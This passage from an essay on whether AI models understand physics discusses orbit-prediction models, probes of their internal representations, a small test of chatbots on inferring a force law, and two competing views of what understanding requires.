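In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true.

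For short time steps there is a simple reason for this:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)².

Given the last two positions, the model only has to compute the acceleration *a*. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on position, which made the task much easier than the one Vafa and colleagues had set. The models that saw 100 positions, and internally represented something closer to Kepler's ellipses, made more accurate predictions.

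None of these models is a language model in the usual sense. The one that Vafa and colleagues trained has 109 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and its training data contained only coordinates. A chatbot's training data includes many textbooks that state Newton's law, and the chatbot can write the law down on request. The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict orbits accurately without having learned the law, but it can't show that a chatbot with full marks in mechanics hasn't learned it.

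A small test in the same paper comes closer. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and ten "outcomes", which were the magnitudes of the force, without saying so. The models had to fill in the other outcomes. In the published example the planet is 27.0 units from the sun when the outcome is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. At the last position it is 25.6 units away, so an inverse-square law gives

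2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0/25.6)² ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Anyone who suspects a force can do this in a minute. Most of the models' answers were poor. The test used only five solar systems and three models that are now old. The task is still instructive because, unlike an exam question, its wording doesn't indicate which law to use.

### Does understanding need the right insides?

On one view, a model understands physics if it can answer every physics question people put to it, in any wording or drawing, explain its answers, and plan experiments that work, because "understanding" is just a name for success of that breadth. Teachers already judge students this way, without inspecting their brains, and it is hard to say what a student who passed every such test would still lack. This view also makes understanding testable. A model that fails on the drone every time has a gap in its understanding, and testers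 can measure how large the gap is.

The other view is that correct answers must also come from the right internal structure. Liu and colleagues argue that prediction is necessary for a model of the world but not sufficient, because a curve-fitter can predict well within the range of its data. If a spacecraft fires its engine halfway round an orbit, Newton's law still gives its path, but the old ellipse does not. On this view, people can use the structure to explain the model's success and judge how far to trust it. However, Liu and colleagues only speculate that a model that uses Newton's law internally would perform better far outside its training data.

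A defender of the first view can accept the spacecraft example and keep that view, because the ellipse's failure there is itself behaviour. Vafa and colleagues' probe is also a behavioural test, which they chose partly because the insides of large models are so hard to interpret. The two sides therefore disagree largely about which tests are broad enough.

Some critics reject the question because of how language models work. In *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) wrote that predicting sequences of words involves no human-like understanding or reasoning. West was more cautious and asked only whether ChatGPT could "project" an understanding, leaving open whether it had one. The orbit models are a problem for the argument from prediction. Liu and colleagues trained all of them to predict the next position, yet some came to represent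 ellipses and others forces, so the training task alone does not determine what a model computes to make its predictions.

Even finding the right quantity inside a model does not show that the model uses it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit and pendulum models with various kinds of added physics. Training on angular momentum improved the orbit forecasts, but in general, models from which they could read a physical quantity more accurately did not always predict motion more reliably over long periods. Showing that a chatbot has the right structure would require finding that structure and then showing that the chatbot's answers depend on it, for far more of physics than one force law.

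The two views fully conflict only over a system that passes every test but works by an immense collection of separate rules. Both sides would expect it to get full marks, but they would disagree about whether it understands physics.
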